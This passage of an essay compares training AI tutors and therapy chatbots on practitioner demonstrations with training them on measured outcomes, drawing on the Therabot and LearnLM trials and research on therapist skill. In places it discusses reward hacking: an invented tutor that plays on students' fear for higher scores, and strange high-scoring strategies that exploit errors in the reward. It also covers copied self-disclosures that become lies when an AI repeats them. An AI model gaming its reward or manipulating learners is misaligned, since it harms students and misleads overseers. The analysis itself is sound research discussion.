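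Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would lead the model to explain to the stuck student about 61% of the time, ask a question 37% of the time, give the answer 2% of the time and almost never play on fear. The expected benefit would rise from 4.29 to 4.64, and the chance of meeting the fear tactic at least once in 150 sessions would fall from 78% to about 4%. But near a temperature of 0, the model always explains, because that is what practitioners do most often, and the benefit drops to 4. If practitioners asked questions half the time and explained 39% of the time, the same setting would reach 6 and close the whole gap. So a copy with its lapses removed can easily beat the average practitioner, but it still follows the most common choice when the best practitioners are in the minority.

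### Beating the best practitioner

Even without voting, a copy can do better than everyone it learned from if each tutor supplies most of the transcripts in their stronger subject. Suppose one tutor handles 90% of algebra problems well and 50% of geometry problems, and another does the reverse. On an equal mix, each handles 70% well. If 80% of the transcripts in each subject come from the tutor who is better at it, an exact copy handles 82% of problems in each subject well (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), even at a temperature of 1. If each tutor supplied half of the transcripts in each subject, the copy would handle 70% well.

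Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection* and tested it with simulated experts writing about invented facts. A model trained on enough of these experts became almost perfectly accurate, though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This worked when the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. That is reasonable to assume of therapists who specialise in eating disorders, since they mostly treat eating disorders, but less so of tutors at a company that assigns students to whoever is free.

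The same researchers also tested whether the model could remove experts' errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When there are many ways to be wrong and each expert errs differently, the right answer can be the most common one even though most experts get the question wrong. The tutors in the earlier calculation, who were right 40% of the time, had only two options, so their most common answer was the wrong one.

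Finally, Abreu and colleagues tested a model on questions that no single expert could answer because each combined facts from two specialities. The model got 34% right, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. An AI tutor might similarly combine one teacher's explanation of fractions with another's way of calming an anxious student. The experiments did not cover what the researchers call *skill discovery*, which matters most to people who favor training on long-term results.

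Pooling data from many practitioners can also obscure what the best ones do. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) argue that chess models trained on thousands of players drift towards an average style and suppress rare but effective moves. They trained a separate model to imitate each of ten grandmasters, combined the five strongest models, and added a component that chooses which ones to draw on for each move. The combination played better than the individual models and a model trained on pooled games.

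However, it did not play better than the grandmasters. The separate copies scored around 0.6 points per game against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, a level any grandmaster would beat easily. These models were small and did not look ahead, so their ability to copy limited them here, rather than the quality of their sources.

Copying a stronger performer can even make a model worse. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that researchers trained a weaker AI agent partly on a stronger one's successful runs in the same software environment. The weaker agent's average success rate fell from 78.0% to 63.1%, with declines on all seven tasks, including a drop of 29.9 points on payroll auditing. Correcting the weaker agent on its own runs worked better, so a company that wants its AI tutor to match its best teacher may need her to correct the tutor's conversations as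 well as supply her own.

### Methods nobody has tried

The case for training on results is strongest where there is nothing to copy. Human tutors work in sessions of about an hour, with a limited number of students and an ordinary memory. There are no transcripts of a tutor who remembers every mistake a student has made since September and reviews the right one for two minutes each evening. Tutors and therapists also learn from people who worked under the same limits, so they may have explored only a small part of what is possible. If an unfamiliar method worked far better than anything they do, only results could reveal it, because they would never be seen using it.

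The best-known example is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program for the board game Go that first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, but they later recognised it as brilliant. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000, so a perfect imitator would almost never have played it, and lowering the temperature would have removed it. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and became even stronger.

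Farquhar and colleagues reply that move 37 was good because the reward in Go is exact. The rules determine who has won, so a program that wins with strange moves has still won. Where the reward may be wrong, a strange strategy with a high score might be a discovery or might exploit an error in the score, and people cannot always tell which. In the invented example, playing on a student's fear is a rare move with a surprisingly high score, and a developer looking only at the scores could easily mistake it for the tutoring equivalent of move 37.

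Farquhar and colleagues accept that this reply has a drawback, since a system that learns only what its overseers understand will also miss excellent strategies they don't. In 2025 they did not recommend their method for the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still limited. They presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

There is also a middle course, at least for methods that people can describe. Researchers can try the nightly two-minute review on some students and compare them with others, using several measures and a follow-up months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly:

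```
students in each group = 16 / d²
```

Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes 400 students per group, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 6,400, which is feasible for a company with millions of users. If the method works, practitioners can start using it and a model can copy them, so the limit on imitation rises as practice improves. But someone has to think of a method before it can be tested, and no one would have proposed AlphaGo's move 37.

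### How much room for improvement there is

If practitioners are already close to the best possible results, the third claim matters little. The hope for large gains from tutoring goes back to Benjamin Bloom's *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), which reported that one-to-one tutoring with regular tests and corrections put the average student two standard deviations above the average in an ordinary class. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of experiments found a much smaller effect for human tutoring, 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring. Computer tutors that gave feedback on each step of a problem, most of which used hand-written rules, had an effect of 0.76.

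Those two figures can support either side. Two very different kinds of tutor had almost the same effect, which may mean that there is not much more to gain. Or it may mean that the computer tutors did what human tutors do, because people designed them that way. Later research has not reliably reproduced Bloom's result, so the gap of about 1.2 standard deviations between his estimate and VanLehn's is not good evidence of room for improvement.

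There is less evidence on today's AI tutors. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 34 measured any later result for the student or the task, and only 15 trained or optimized a system specifically for tutoring. The trial in which an algorithm chose students' practice problems suggests that there is some room to improve the order of the material, but it did not test better ways of talking to students.

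Psychotherapists and researchers have been looking for better methods for more than half a century. *Are Psychotherapies for Young People Growing Stronger?* (John Weisz and colleagues, 2019) combined 453 randomized trials published since the 1960s. The measured effects had not grown significantly for anxiety or attention problems, and they had shrunk for depression and conduct problems. Stricter trials and better care in the comparison groups could explain part of this, but there is still little sign of steady progress. Talking treatments may be near their limit for these problems, or the search may have stayed too close to what therapists already do, as the outcome side complains. Therapists' results also differ, so there may be some room for improvement within existing practice.

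Poor average results do not prove that much better ones are possible. When a dean dismissed the Oregon formula because it explained only about 16% of the variation in students' success, Dawes asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable. Some of what happens to a student over a year depends on illness, friends and luck, which a tutor can do little about. Nobody knows how far current practice falls short of the best possible practice in either field, and the trials give little reason to assume that the gap is huge.

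### Average skill for people who have no practitioner

An AI that copies the average practitioner could still be very valuable, because many people have no tutor, coach or therapist. Goldberg similarly argued in 1970 that once a formula has captured an expert's judgement, using it costs much less than the expert's time.

Suppose 20 out of 100 students have a human tutor, and having no tutor scores 0. Giving the other 80 an average AI tutor would add 80 × 4.29, or about 343 points. Improving the tutoring of the 20 from average to the best known move would add 20 × 1.71, or about 34. Wider access is worth more unless over 71% of students already have a tutor. The numbers are invented, and students without a tutor still have teachers and books, so the real advantage of wider access would be smaller, but probably still large where few people can get help.

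This is a good argument for AI tutors but a weaker one for imitation. A system trained on results would be just as easy to copy, and if it reached 6, all 100 students could have it. Access favours imitation only if imitation is ready sooner or is safer to give to people without a practitioner's supervision. A delay can matter a lot, because students without a tutor would each lose 4.29 points by waiting a year. A system that scores 6 instead of 4.29 would need about two and a half years to make up for that loss.

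## Whether imitation passes on practitioners' errors

If one AI tutor serves millions of students, the mistakes of the practitioners it copies can reach all of them. Training on many practitioners or lowering the sampling temperature removes their occasional slips, but not mistakes that most of them share. Neither helps when a practitioner was right to say something but an AI would be wrong to repeat it. Research teams at Dartmouth College and Google ran into these problems early. Each first trained a model on real conversations between people, then switched to dialogues written for training.

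### Three versions of Therabot

The clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson, the psychiatrist Michael Heinz and their colleagues at Dartmouth began building Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in 2019. They trained every version by imitation, and the versions differed mainly in whom they imitated.

Jacobson's team started with online forums where people with mental health problems support one another. In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, Jacobson explained that they chose forums because studies had found that cancer survivors benefited from them. The team trained a model on hundreds of thousands of forum conversations, then told it they felt depressed and asked what to do. It replied that it could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

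This was a reasonable prediction, because when someone on a forum describes being depressed, the next message often comes from another depressed person. Learning that someone else feels the same may comfort the reader, but a chatbot can't offer that comfort because it isn't a fellow sufferer. A close copy of a helpful message may therefore not have the same effect, because the effect can depend on who sent it.

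Next, the team built a new model from thousands of training videos in which therapists talk with patients or with actors playing patients. The new model answered the same question with "mm-hmm" and then told the user to go on. It usually traced the user's problems to their parents within about five turns, although nobody had mentioned parents, as Jacobson pointed out on Depresh Mode (2025). The team judged about one reply in ten to be both personal and clinically acceptable. A therapist who nods and says "mm-hmm" may be doing the right thing, but the same reply is useless on a screen. Some therapists in the videos may also have had grounds for bringing up a patient's parents, but the model copied the interpretation without having those grounds.

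For the third version, the team wrote its own dialogues. They searched treatment manuals that researchers had tested in randomized trials for techniques that would work in a chat. They invented patients, each with a problem and a personality, and wrote both sides of the conversation, giving the therapist the best reply they could think of. A second team member reviewed every dialogue before it went into the training data. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the project.

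By mid-2022, the team judged about nine replies in ten to be what they wanted, up from one in ten. Both figures are the developers' own ratings. When they found a remaining weakness, such as a willingness to help an underweight user lose weight, they wrote more examples to correct it. They also changed the underlying models over the years, so better data may not explain the whole improvement. Jacobson told Stephanie Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that they used Falcon and Llama 2 for the version they later tested on patients.

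Therabot was not rewarded in training when patients recovered. But the manuals described treatments that had done well in trials, so most of the knowledge in the dialogues about what would help patients later came from research rather than from any one therapist's experience.

### What the Therabot trial found

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used Meta ads to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

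The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, gives the changes on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27:

| Average change in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports a 51% reduction in symptoms, but that figure compares Therabot's users with themselves before the trial. Their scores fell by 7.93 points, and a fall of 5 is usually enough to matter to a patient. But people on the waiting list also improved, so only 3.71 of those points, a little under half, can be credited to having access to Therabot.

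The other benefits after eight weeks were 0.79 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.63 for concerns about weight. The estimate for weight concerns is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.18. Only seven people left the study.

Staff read Therabot's messages soon after it sent them, and had to step in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply. The team had not foreseen that Therabot would give medical advice. When several users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection, it suggested treatments instead of sending them to a doctor. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable, but the team had never wanted Therabot to give it. Presumably the training dialogues contained too few examples of declining such questions, so the model relied on what it had learned before the team trained it.

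The Therabot trial is reasonable evidence that a chatbot trained by imitation can help people for two months, but it cannot show that the expert dialogues caused the improvement. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, and about 27% were receiving other treatment. The psychiatrist John Torous pointed out in The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* that ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, might have helped as much, since the trial didn't compare Therabot with either.

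A later trial of a different chatbot makes that a serious possibility. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no chatbot in 147 adults over three weeks. Depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 with ChatGPT, relative to no chatbot. The therapy chatbot's developers had adapted it through prompts and special software, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two chatbots. Therabot might still do better than ChatGPT, but nobody has shown that it does.

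The Dartmouth team also did not compare Therabot directly with human therapists. Jacobson says its effects were similar to those of good outpatient therapy, but he is comparing results from different studies, with different patients and control groups. Valley News (2026) reported in August that Therabot was still available only in research studies.

### How Google stopped copying recorded tutors

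Google's LearnLM-Tutor was an early version of the model in the UK classroom trial. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes five successive models, M0 to M4, all adapted for tutoring by supervised fine-tuning. The table shows each model's training data and two of its ratings (higher is better).

| Model | Recorded human tutoring | AI role-play | Converted maths solutions | Teacher-written conversations | Experts' rating of the teaching | Learners' rating of how much they learned |
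|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Yes | No | No | No | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| M1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| M2 | No | Yes | Yes | 10% of them | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| M3 | No | Yes | Yes | All | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| M4 | No | Yes | Yes | All, with extra weight | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The recorded tutoring came from 100 text-only conversations in which Google paid experienced educators to help learners master the content of a video in 45 minutes. Both sides found it unnatural to take strict turns, so the researchers let them type whenever they liked, and questions and answers ended up out of order. Tutors also chatted about their pay, the study's software and their own lives, and some were much better than others at teaching by chat. After M1, the researchers dropped these conversations as too noisy.

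For the role-play data, one AI model played the tutor and another the learner, and the researchers filtered and edited the results. They also turned written solutions to school maths problems into dialogues. They asked teachers to write a few "golden" conversations that showed everything they wanted the model to do, such as adjusting an explanation after feedback. Teachers sometimes used AI for a first draft. According to the researchers, examples with more human input taught the model style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the more synthetic ones taught it how to find and correct mistakes.

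Experts' ratings rose most between M1 and M2, but the researchers removed the recorded tutoring while also adding two new sources, so the ratings can't show how much each change contributed. M4 also used a newer base model, which probably helped. Learners noticed less of a difference. Their rating of how much they had learned went from 0.79 to 0.80 between M1 and M2, although their confidence in solving similar problems alone rose from 0.66 to 0.83. None of these ratings measures what learners could do afterwards.

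Google changed its approach again later that year. *LearnLM* (2024) reports that schools and education companies wanted different, sometimes contradictory, things from a tutor. Google's researchers stopped trying to train one ideal teaching style and instead began each training conversation with an instruction describing the teaching in it, so that a teacher or developer could later ask for the style they wanted.

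They also added reinforcement learning. Raters judged how well each response followed its instruction, and a reward model learned to predict their judgements. This worked considerably better than supervised fine-tuning alone, but the reward was still based on raters' approval rather than a delayed outcome.

In the UK trial, students who had short sessions with LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on the next topic than students who had only human tutors, according to Google Cloud. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the trial of 165 students as exploratory. The result is encouraging for training on experts' judgement, but too uncertain to show that LearnLM teaches better than human tutors.

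### What practitioners do and what they think they should do

A recorded conversation shows what a practitioner did with a real person, who could get bored, misunderstand or walk out. In a dialogue written for training, an expert shows what they think a practitioner should do, and usually writes the other person's lines too. Both kinds of demonstration can be used to train a model with the same loss, but the model learns different mistakes from each.

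Written dialogues leave out lapses, such as a tired tutor giving away the answer, unless they are meant as a warning. But the writer may never find out that an explanation is confusing, because an invented student tends to understand it when the writer needs them to. A tutor working with a real student usually finds out.

Google's work on AI tutors shows how a sound principle can be applied too strictly. Educators had told the team that a tutor shouldn't give away solutions too early. The early models asked so many questions that users became frustrated and learned more slowly, and the team had to steer later models towards asking less. One of the AI graders used in testing counted even confirming a student's correct answer as giving it away, which is stricter than most teachers would be with a student in front of them.

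Experts can also share a false belief. Many teachers think that students learn better when the teaching matches their "learning style", such as visual or auditory. In *Learning Styles* (2008), Pashler and colleagues reviewed the research and found almost no good evidence for this. In a 2012 survey by Dekker and colleagues, more than 90% of British and Dutch teachers believed it. If a teacher wrote the idea into a training dialogue, a second teacher reviewing it would probably let it through. A model trained on such dialogues might even apply the idea more consistently than teachers do, since many of them profess it without using it much in class.

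Experts disagree on many points. Jurenka and colleagues measured how much their expert raters agreed about individual tutor messages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For LearnLM-Tutor's messages, overall agreement was about 0.36. It was 0.66 on whether the tutor explained concepts clearly, but close to zero on whether it kept track of the student's motivation. A developer who trains a model on expert judgments therefore has to decide which experts to follow when they disagree.

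Therabot's dialogues had some protection against practitioners' errors because their writers followed manuals that researchers had tested on patients. Testing a manual can reveal an expert's mistakes, as working with a real client can, but with evidence from many more clients. However, that evidence covers only what the trials tested. If a manual devotes the fourth session to avoidance, a trial may show that the whole course works without showing whether a particular sentence in that session helped.

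### Who counts as skilled

A company that prefers recordings could try to avoid bad habits by recording only skilled practitioners. But it would first have to identify them, and the obvious signs of skill are unreliable.

In a 2013 review, Baldwin and Imel attributed about 5% of the variation in clients' results to differences between therapists, with about 3% in controlled trials and 7% in ordinary practice. Much of the rest depends on the clients and their lives. At 5%, the standard deviation between therapists is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22, of the standard deviation between clients. Clients of a therapist who is better than 84% of colleagues would therefore finish about 0.45 standard deviations ahead of clients whose therapist is better than only 16%.

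Years of practice are a poor guide to which therapists are better. Researchers had argued in the Psychotherapy Bulletin that experience does not improve results, and the largest study to follow the same therapists over time mostly supports this. *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (Goldberg et al., 2016) tracked 170 therapists and more than 6,500 patients over an average of about five years per therapist. Results got very slightly worse as therapists gained experience, though fewer patients dropped out early. Some therapists did improve, but a company choosing therapists for an AI to copy can't assume that experience has made them better.

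Client or student satisfaction may be even more misleading. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in required courses, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and then requires them to take more advanced courses in the same subjects. Carrell and West could therefore measure how each professor affected students' marks in that course and in later ones.

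Professors whose students did well in the first course tended to get better ratings from them, but those students later did worse in the advanced courses than students who had started with other professors. Students of less experienced professors tended to get better marks at first, and students of more experienced professors tended to get better marks later. Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced professors may have kept closer to the exam material, while the others taught for deeper understanding.

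An AI company that copied the academy's highest-rated professors would have tended to copy those who left students less prepared for the next course. It would have made the same mistake if it had ranked professors by their students' exam results in their own courses. The company would have needed to wait for students' results in the advanced courses, and a ranking based on those would have been fair only because the academy assigned students to professors at random.

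### Choosing practitioners by results

Suppose a therapy company does wait, and ranks its therapists by how their clients are doing six months later. Some therapists will look good because they had lucky caseloads. The *reliability* of the ranking is the share of the variation in therapists' average results that comes from real differences between them. With n clients per therapist, and a share ρ (rho) of the variance in outcomes due to therapists, it is:

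```
reliability = n·ρ / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)
            = 30 × 0.05 / (1 + 29 × 0.05)
            = 1.50 / 2.45
            ≈ 0.61
```

When therapists have 30 clients each, about 61% of the variation in their average results reflects real differences between them and 39% is luck. If results follow a bell curve, the top-scoring tenth of therapists will appear to be 0.50 standard deviations of client outcomes better than average, but their real advantage will be 0.61 times that, or about 0.31. Only a little over half of them will truly belong in the top tenth.

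An improvement of 0.31 standard deviations would still be well worth having if a model could copy whatever produced it. Raising the reliability to 0.9 would require 171 clients with a measured outcome for each therapist. If therapists accounted for only 3% of the variance in outcomes, as in controlled trials, 30 clients each would give a reliability of 0.48.

The formula also assumes that therapists get similar clients. But a clinic may send its most difficult patients to its best therapist, who then looks worse than she is. Including more clients per therapist would not fix this, since a biased ranking can be consistent from year to year. The company could adjust for how ill clients were at the start, but only as far as its records show this.

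*Filtered imitation* means training a model only on demonstrations followed by good measured results, or only on demonstrations from practitioners with such results. It is a mild form of outcome optimization, because measured results determine which transcripts the model learns from.

It is mild because the model still learns only things that some therapist did, and because the company selects whole therapists rather than rewarding individual replies. The selection can also shift behaviour only so far. If each therapist supplies equally many transcripts, keeping the top tenth can make a habit at most ten times as common. A manipulative tactic that raised scores could still go from 1% of the demonstrations to 10%.

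A company could avoid using outcomes by asking supervisors to choose which therapists the AI should copy. But then it would be relying on experts' views of good practice, including their shared beliefs and disagreements.

### When the practitioner was right and the copy is wrong

Even a perfect practitioner can give misleading demonstrations, because she often responds to something the transcript leaves out. Jurenka and colleagues list things that a text-based AI lacks, including the student's face, tone of voice, memories of earlier lessons and a shared diagram. Dominic Candido, a psychologist who has practised for 35 years, made a similar point to Valley News. He teaches trainees to attend to what a patient says and also to work out what the patient is thinking, partly from behaviour that never appears in a chat.

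Suppose 80% of stuck students are calm and 20% are frustrated, but what they type looks the same. The tutor can see their faces, so she asks the calm ones a guiding question and gives the frustrated ones an explanation, and she is right every time. In this invented example, the right choice is worth 6 and the wrong one 2.

| Who responds | Right move for calm students | Right move for frustrated students | Average benefit |
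|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor | 100% | 100% | 6.00 |
| An exact copy of the transcripts | 80% | 20% | 4.72 |
| The copy at a temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% | 5.20 |

The AI copy of the tutor makes mistakes that the tutor never made. Lowering its sampling temperature raises its average performance, but then every frustrated student gets a question when she needs an explanation. Training on more transcripts from the same tutor, or on transcripts from a better one, wouldn't help.

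The problem can get worse over a conversation. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the Foundations* that a model trained on such records can treat its own actions as evidence about things it can't observe. In the transcripts, the human tutor explains only when a student is frustrated, so an explanation is a reliable sign of frustration. With a calm student, the AI tutor would still explain 20% of the time by chance, and it would then predict what the human tutor would say next to a frustrated student. Unless the student types something that shows she is calm, the AI may go on treating her as frustrated for the rest of the session.

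One remedy is DAgger, in which an expert corrects the model's own conversations. The model then learns what to do after its own explanation, instead of treating that explanation as evidence about the student, as it could if a tutor had given it.

Some statements become false when an AI makes them. The human tutors Google recorded talked about their own feelings and experiences, and sometimes remarked that time was up. If a tutor tells a student that she found fractions hard at school too, that may be honest and encouraging. An AI tutor that copied her would be lying, even though nobody meant to teach it to lie.

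Human tutors can also count on students to be polite. Most students will put up with a few guiding questions from a person, but, as Jurenka and colleagues note, they feel free to demand the answer from an AI or leave. A question that worked for a human tutor because the student felt obliged to try may fail when an AI asks it in the same words.

Demonstrations written specially for training can still teach a model errors. In Google's role-play data, when the AI learner decided to make a mistake, the software told the AI tutor about it. The resulting dialogues show the tutor catching every mistake but leave out the tip-off. A model trained on them may learn to check the algebra itself, if it is able to. Otherwise it may learn to announce mistakes confidently even though it can't detect them. Therabot's writers had a similar advantage, since they had invented the patients and knew what was wrong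 before the patients described it.

Developers could prevent this by having one person play the patient and another, who sees only what the patient types, write the therapist's replies. In Google's recorded tutoring sessions, the tutors similarly knew their learners only through the chat. When the team dropped those conversations for being noisy, it also lost examples of tutors who had as little information about the learner as the AI would have.

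## Whether imitation can fit the individual, and what results add

A good tutor personalizes teaching in two ways. The first is responding to what a student has said and done, as when she writes that she is lost and the tutor slows down. A model can learn this from demonstrations. The second is discovering what works for her, as when a tutor tries two methods for a month and finds that she remembers more from worked examples than from diagrams. This needs feedback on results. People who favour training on results often doubt that a model copying other tutors could adapt to each student, but they are treating these two skills as one.

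### Responding to what a person says and does

Imitation training pairs each response with its situation, including the conversation so far, so a model can learn to reply differently to different students. If tutors in the transcripts explain to students who write "I'm lost" and question students who write "I think I see it", the model gets a lower loss by doing the same. If the records cover several sessions with the same student, it can also learn to bring up a mistake from three weeks ago. It still can't respond to anything missing from the transcript, and it needs enough examples of each kind of student.

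Some current chatbots do this unevenly. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one chatbot session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They compared the chatbot's competence ratings with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies. Overall, the chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below the therapists. The gap was only 0.08 against the six best-conducted studies, which could be chance, and the chatbot scored 0.52 higher than therapists in five studies of middling quality. The result depends heavily on which studies of human therapists one trusts.

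The chatbot and human therapists differed more clearly on individual skills than on total scores. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot did better at warmth and empathy but worse at finding the beliefs behind a client's problem, leading clients to their own insights and fitting its techniques to the client. It reached the usual threshold for competence, 40 points out of 66, in 30 of the 65 sessions.

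This is only weak evidence against imitation. The researchers steered the chatbot with a second model, which tracked the time and moved the session from one stage to the next, so the weak tailoring may come from that design. A single 30-minute session also gives any therapist little time to learn about a client. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and they used a scale meant for audio and video recordings. Above all, the scale measures how well someone conducts CBT, not whether the client gets better.

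Emora Health, a mental-health care company, describes a test whose main result was more favorable to AI. Twenty-two clinicians rated text-only CBT sessions without knowing who had conducted them. One of the AI systems had extra software that checked the client's messages for signs of emotion and risk and revised the AI's drafts before the client saw them. Only six human therapists took part, and the company has an interest in the result, but the test does suggest that poor tailoring by chatbots can be improved.

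AI tutors have a similar problem. In 20 of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, the tutor kept an explicit estimate of what the student knew, and in 14 of those it used the estimate to choose its next move. They also cite one experiment in which tutors' replies changed little when the student's errors changed, and another in which tutors set to a certain proficiency level drifted from it in long conversations.

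Better responses don't necessarily require training on results. In *REAT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models review old tutoring conversations, rewrite the weak replies and store the lesson from each good reply. Each lesson was filed under the student's type of error and emotional state, so the tutor could look up the closest match when a new student got stuck. This raised a small model's average score from 80.6 to 82.8 out of 100, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 80.8. But the students were simulated and an AI did the scoring, so the study doesn't show whether real students would learn more.

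### Discovering what works for one person

Suppose two students have written the same messages and made the same mistakes so far, but one learns better from diagrams and the other from worked examples. A tutor can't tell from their transcripts which method suits which student, so someone has to try both methods and see how well each student learns.

Human tutors adjust their approach to a student's results all the time, and a model can copy how they do it. If tutors switch approaches after a student fails two problems, a model trained on their transcripts will tend to do the same. It then adapts to results within the conversation, even though it was not rewarded for results in training. However, it can use only the results that appear in the conversation, and it will experiment only about as well as the tutors did. Tutors seldom find out what a student still knows a year later, so their transcripts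 contain few examples of adjusting to that.

Asking people beforehand what they want is not a reliable substitute. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) cite an experiment in which CBT skills training worked no better when it matched the preferences patients had stated. They argue that neither clinicians nor patients may be able to judge in advance who needs the most intensive treatment.

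Learning which method works best for one person from that person's own results is slow but possible. Suppose that worked examples, compared with diagrams, raise a student's weekly quiz scores by half the standard deviation of her own week-to-week scores. After five quizzes with each method, the probability that the better method has the higher average is about 79%. After ten with each, it is about 87%, but that takes twenty weeks, ten of them spent on the worse method. If the true difference is only 0.2 standard deviations, the probability after ten quizzes with each is 67%, compared with 50% for picking a method by coin toss.

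The June exam doesn't allow even this much. She sits it once, after one year of teaching, and nobody can see what mark she would have got after a different year. A system trained on a delayed outcome that comes once per person can only discover what works for students who resemble her, and then treat her as one of them. How much that helps depends on whether the records contain the traits that matter, and on how much people differ in what works for them. The evidence for learning styles is poor, and personalization has added little in experiments on AI persuasion, so there is reason for caution here.

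### Learning which patients need a therapist

Piette and his colleagues then tested a system that learned from patients' results, in a trial from 2017 to 2020. They recruited 278 patients with chronic back pain from the US veterans' health service and gave all of them ten weeks of CBT. They offered the comparison group ten 45-minute phone calls with a therapist. For each patient in the other group, an algorithm recommended a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call, or a recorded message with a therapist's feedback every week.

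These patients reported their pain, sleep, mood and step counts in a short automated call every day. The algorithm judged their progress by a score that combined steps with how much pain interfered with their lives, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard care* (2022). Under the plan Piette and colleagues had published, the algorithm would learn from similar patients as well as from each patient's own record. It would also choose by probability instead of a fixed rule, so that it kept trying alternatives.

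The main outcome was a disability questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24, with lower scores better. Neuroscience News gives the results:

| Result | Algorithm chose the session | Standard phone therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in disability score, 3 months | 0.72 points lower (95% interval: 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) | – |
| Difference in disability score, 6 months | 1.24 points lower (95% interval: 2.48 lower to 0) | – |
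| Meaningful improvement in disability, 6 months | 37% | 19% |
| Meaningful improvement in pain intensity, 6 months | 29% | 17% |
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% |

The trial showed that, at both dates, the new programme was not worse than standard therapy by more than a margin the researchers had fixed in advance. It also used 30% as much of the therapists' time. The programme did better than the researchers had predicted from simulations before the trial, when they expected it to deliver 93% of the benefit for 44% of the time.

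The trial can't show how much the learning contributed, because the patients whose sessions the algorithm chose also had daily calls and many shorter sessions, and far more of them finished the course. A fairer test of the algorithm would have added a group that received the same three kinds of session, assigned at random or by a simple rule.

A later trial strengthens the doubt. ReachMD reports that veterans who followed an 11-week self-directed CBT programme with weekly personal recorded feedback had pain-interference scores almost a point lower after four months than veterans who saw a clinician. They also completed more of their sessions. Recorded feedback may therefore suit many patients with chronic pain, whether or not an algorithm decides who gets it. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a planned series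 of randomized trials of a more conversational approach, a fully automated chatbot called Wysa for Chronic Pain.

### Learning which problem comes next

The best recent evidence from education is a five-month trial of adaptive practice problems in high schools. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports that 770 students from ten schools in Taipei took a Python course with the same lectures and the same chatbot. For half of them, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each next problem from four levels. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. Angel Chung, who led the work, told the Star-Telegram that converting this gain into six to nine months of schooling was "not a perfect estimate".

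The trial is not a pure case of outcome optimization, because exam marks played no part in the training. The algorithm earned a reward of 1 when it chose the difficulty that the designers thought right for a student's current skill, and lost 0.25 for each level it was off. The designers based those targets on teaching expertise and a pilot study. The algorithm planned up to ten problems ahead, but only to match those targets.

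The algorithm did learn about each student from results that arrived within minutes. A language model counted how many serious attempts a student needed to solve each problem, ignoring corrected typos and the like, and the algorithm used these counts to update its estimates of her skill and speed of learning. The trial therefore supports a mixture in which experts decide what good teaching looks like and quick results are used to track each student's progress.

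The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching instructions and found no meaningful difference in exam results. All the versions refused to give direct answers and differed only in emphasis, so a tutor's wording may still matter. But the result suggests that the effects of wording are harder to detect than the effects of the order of practice.

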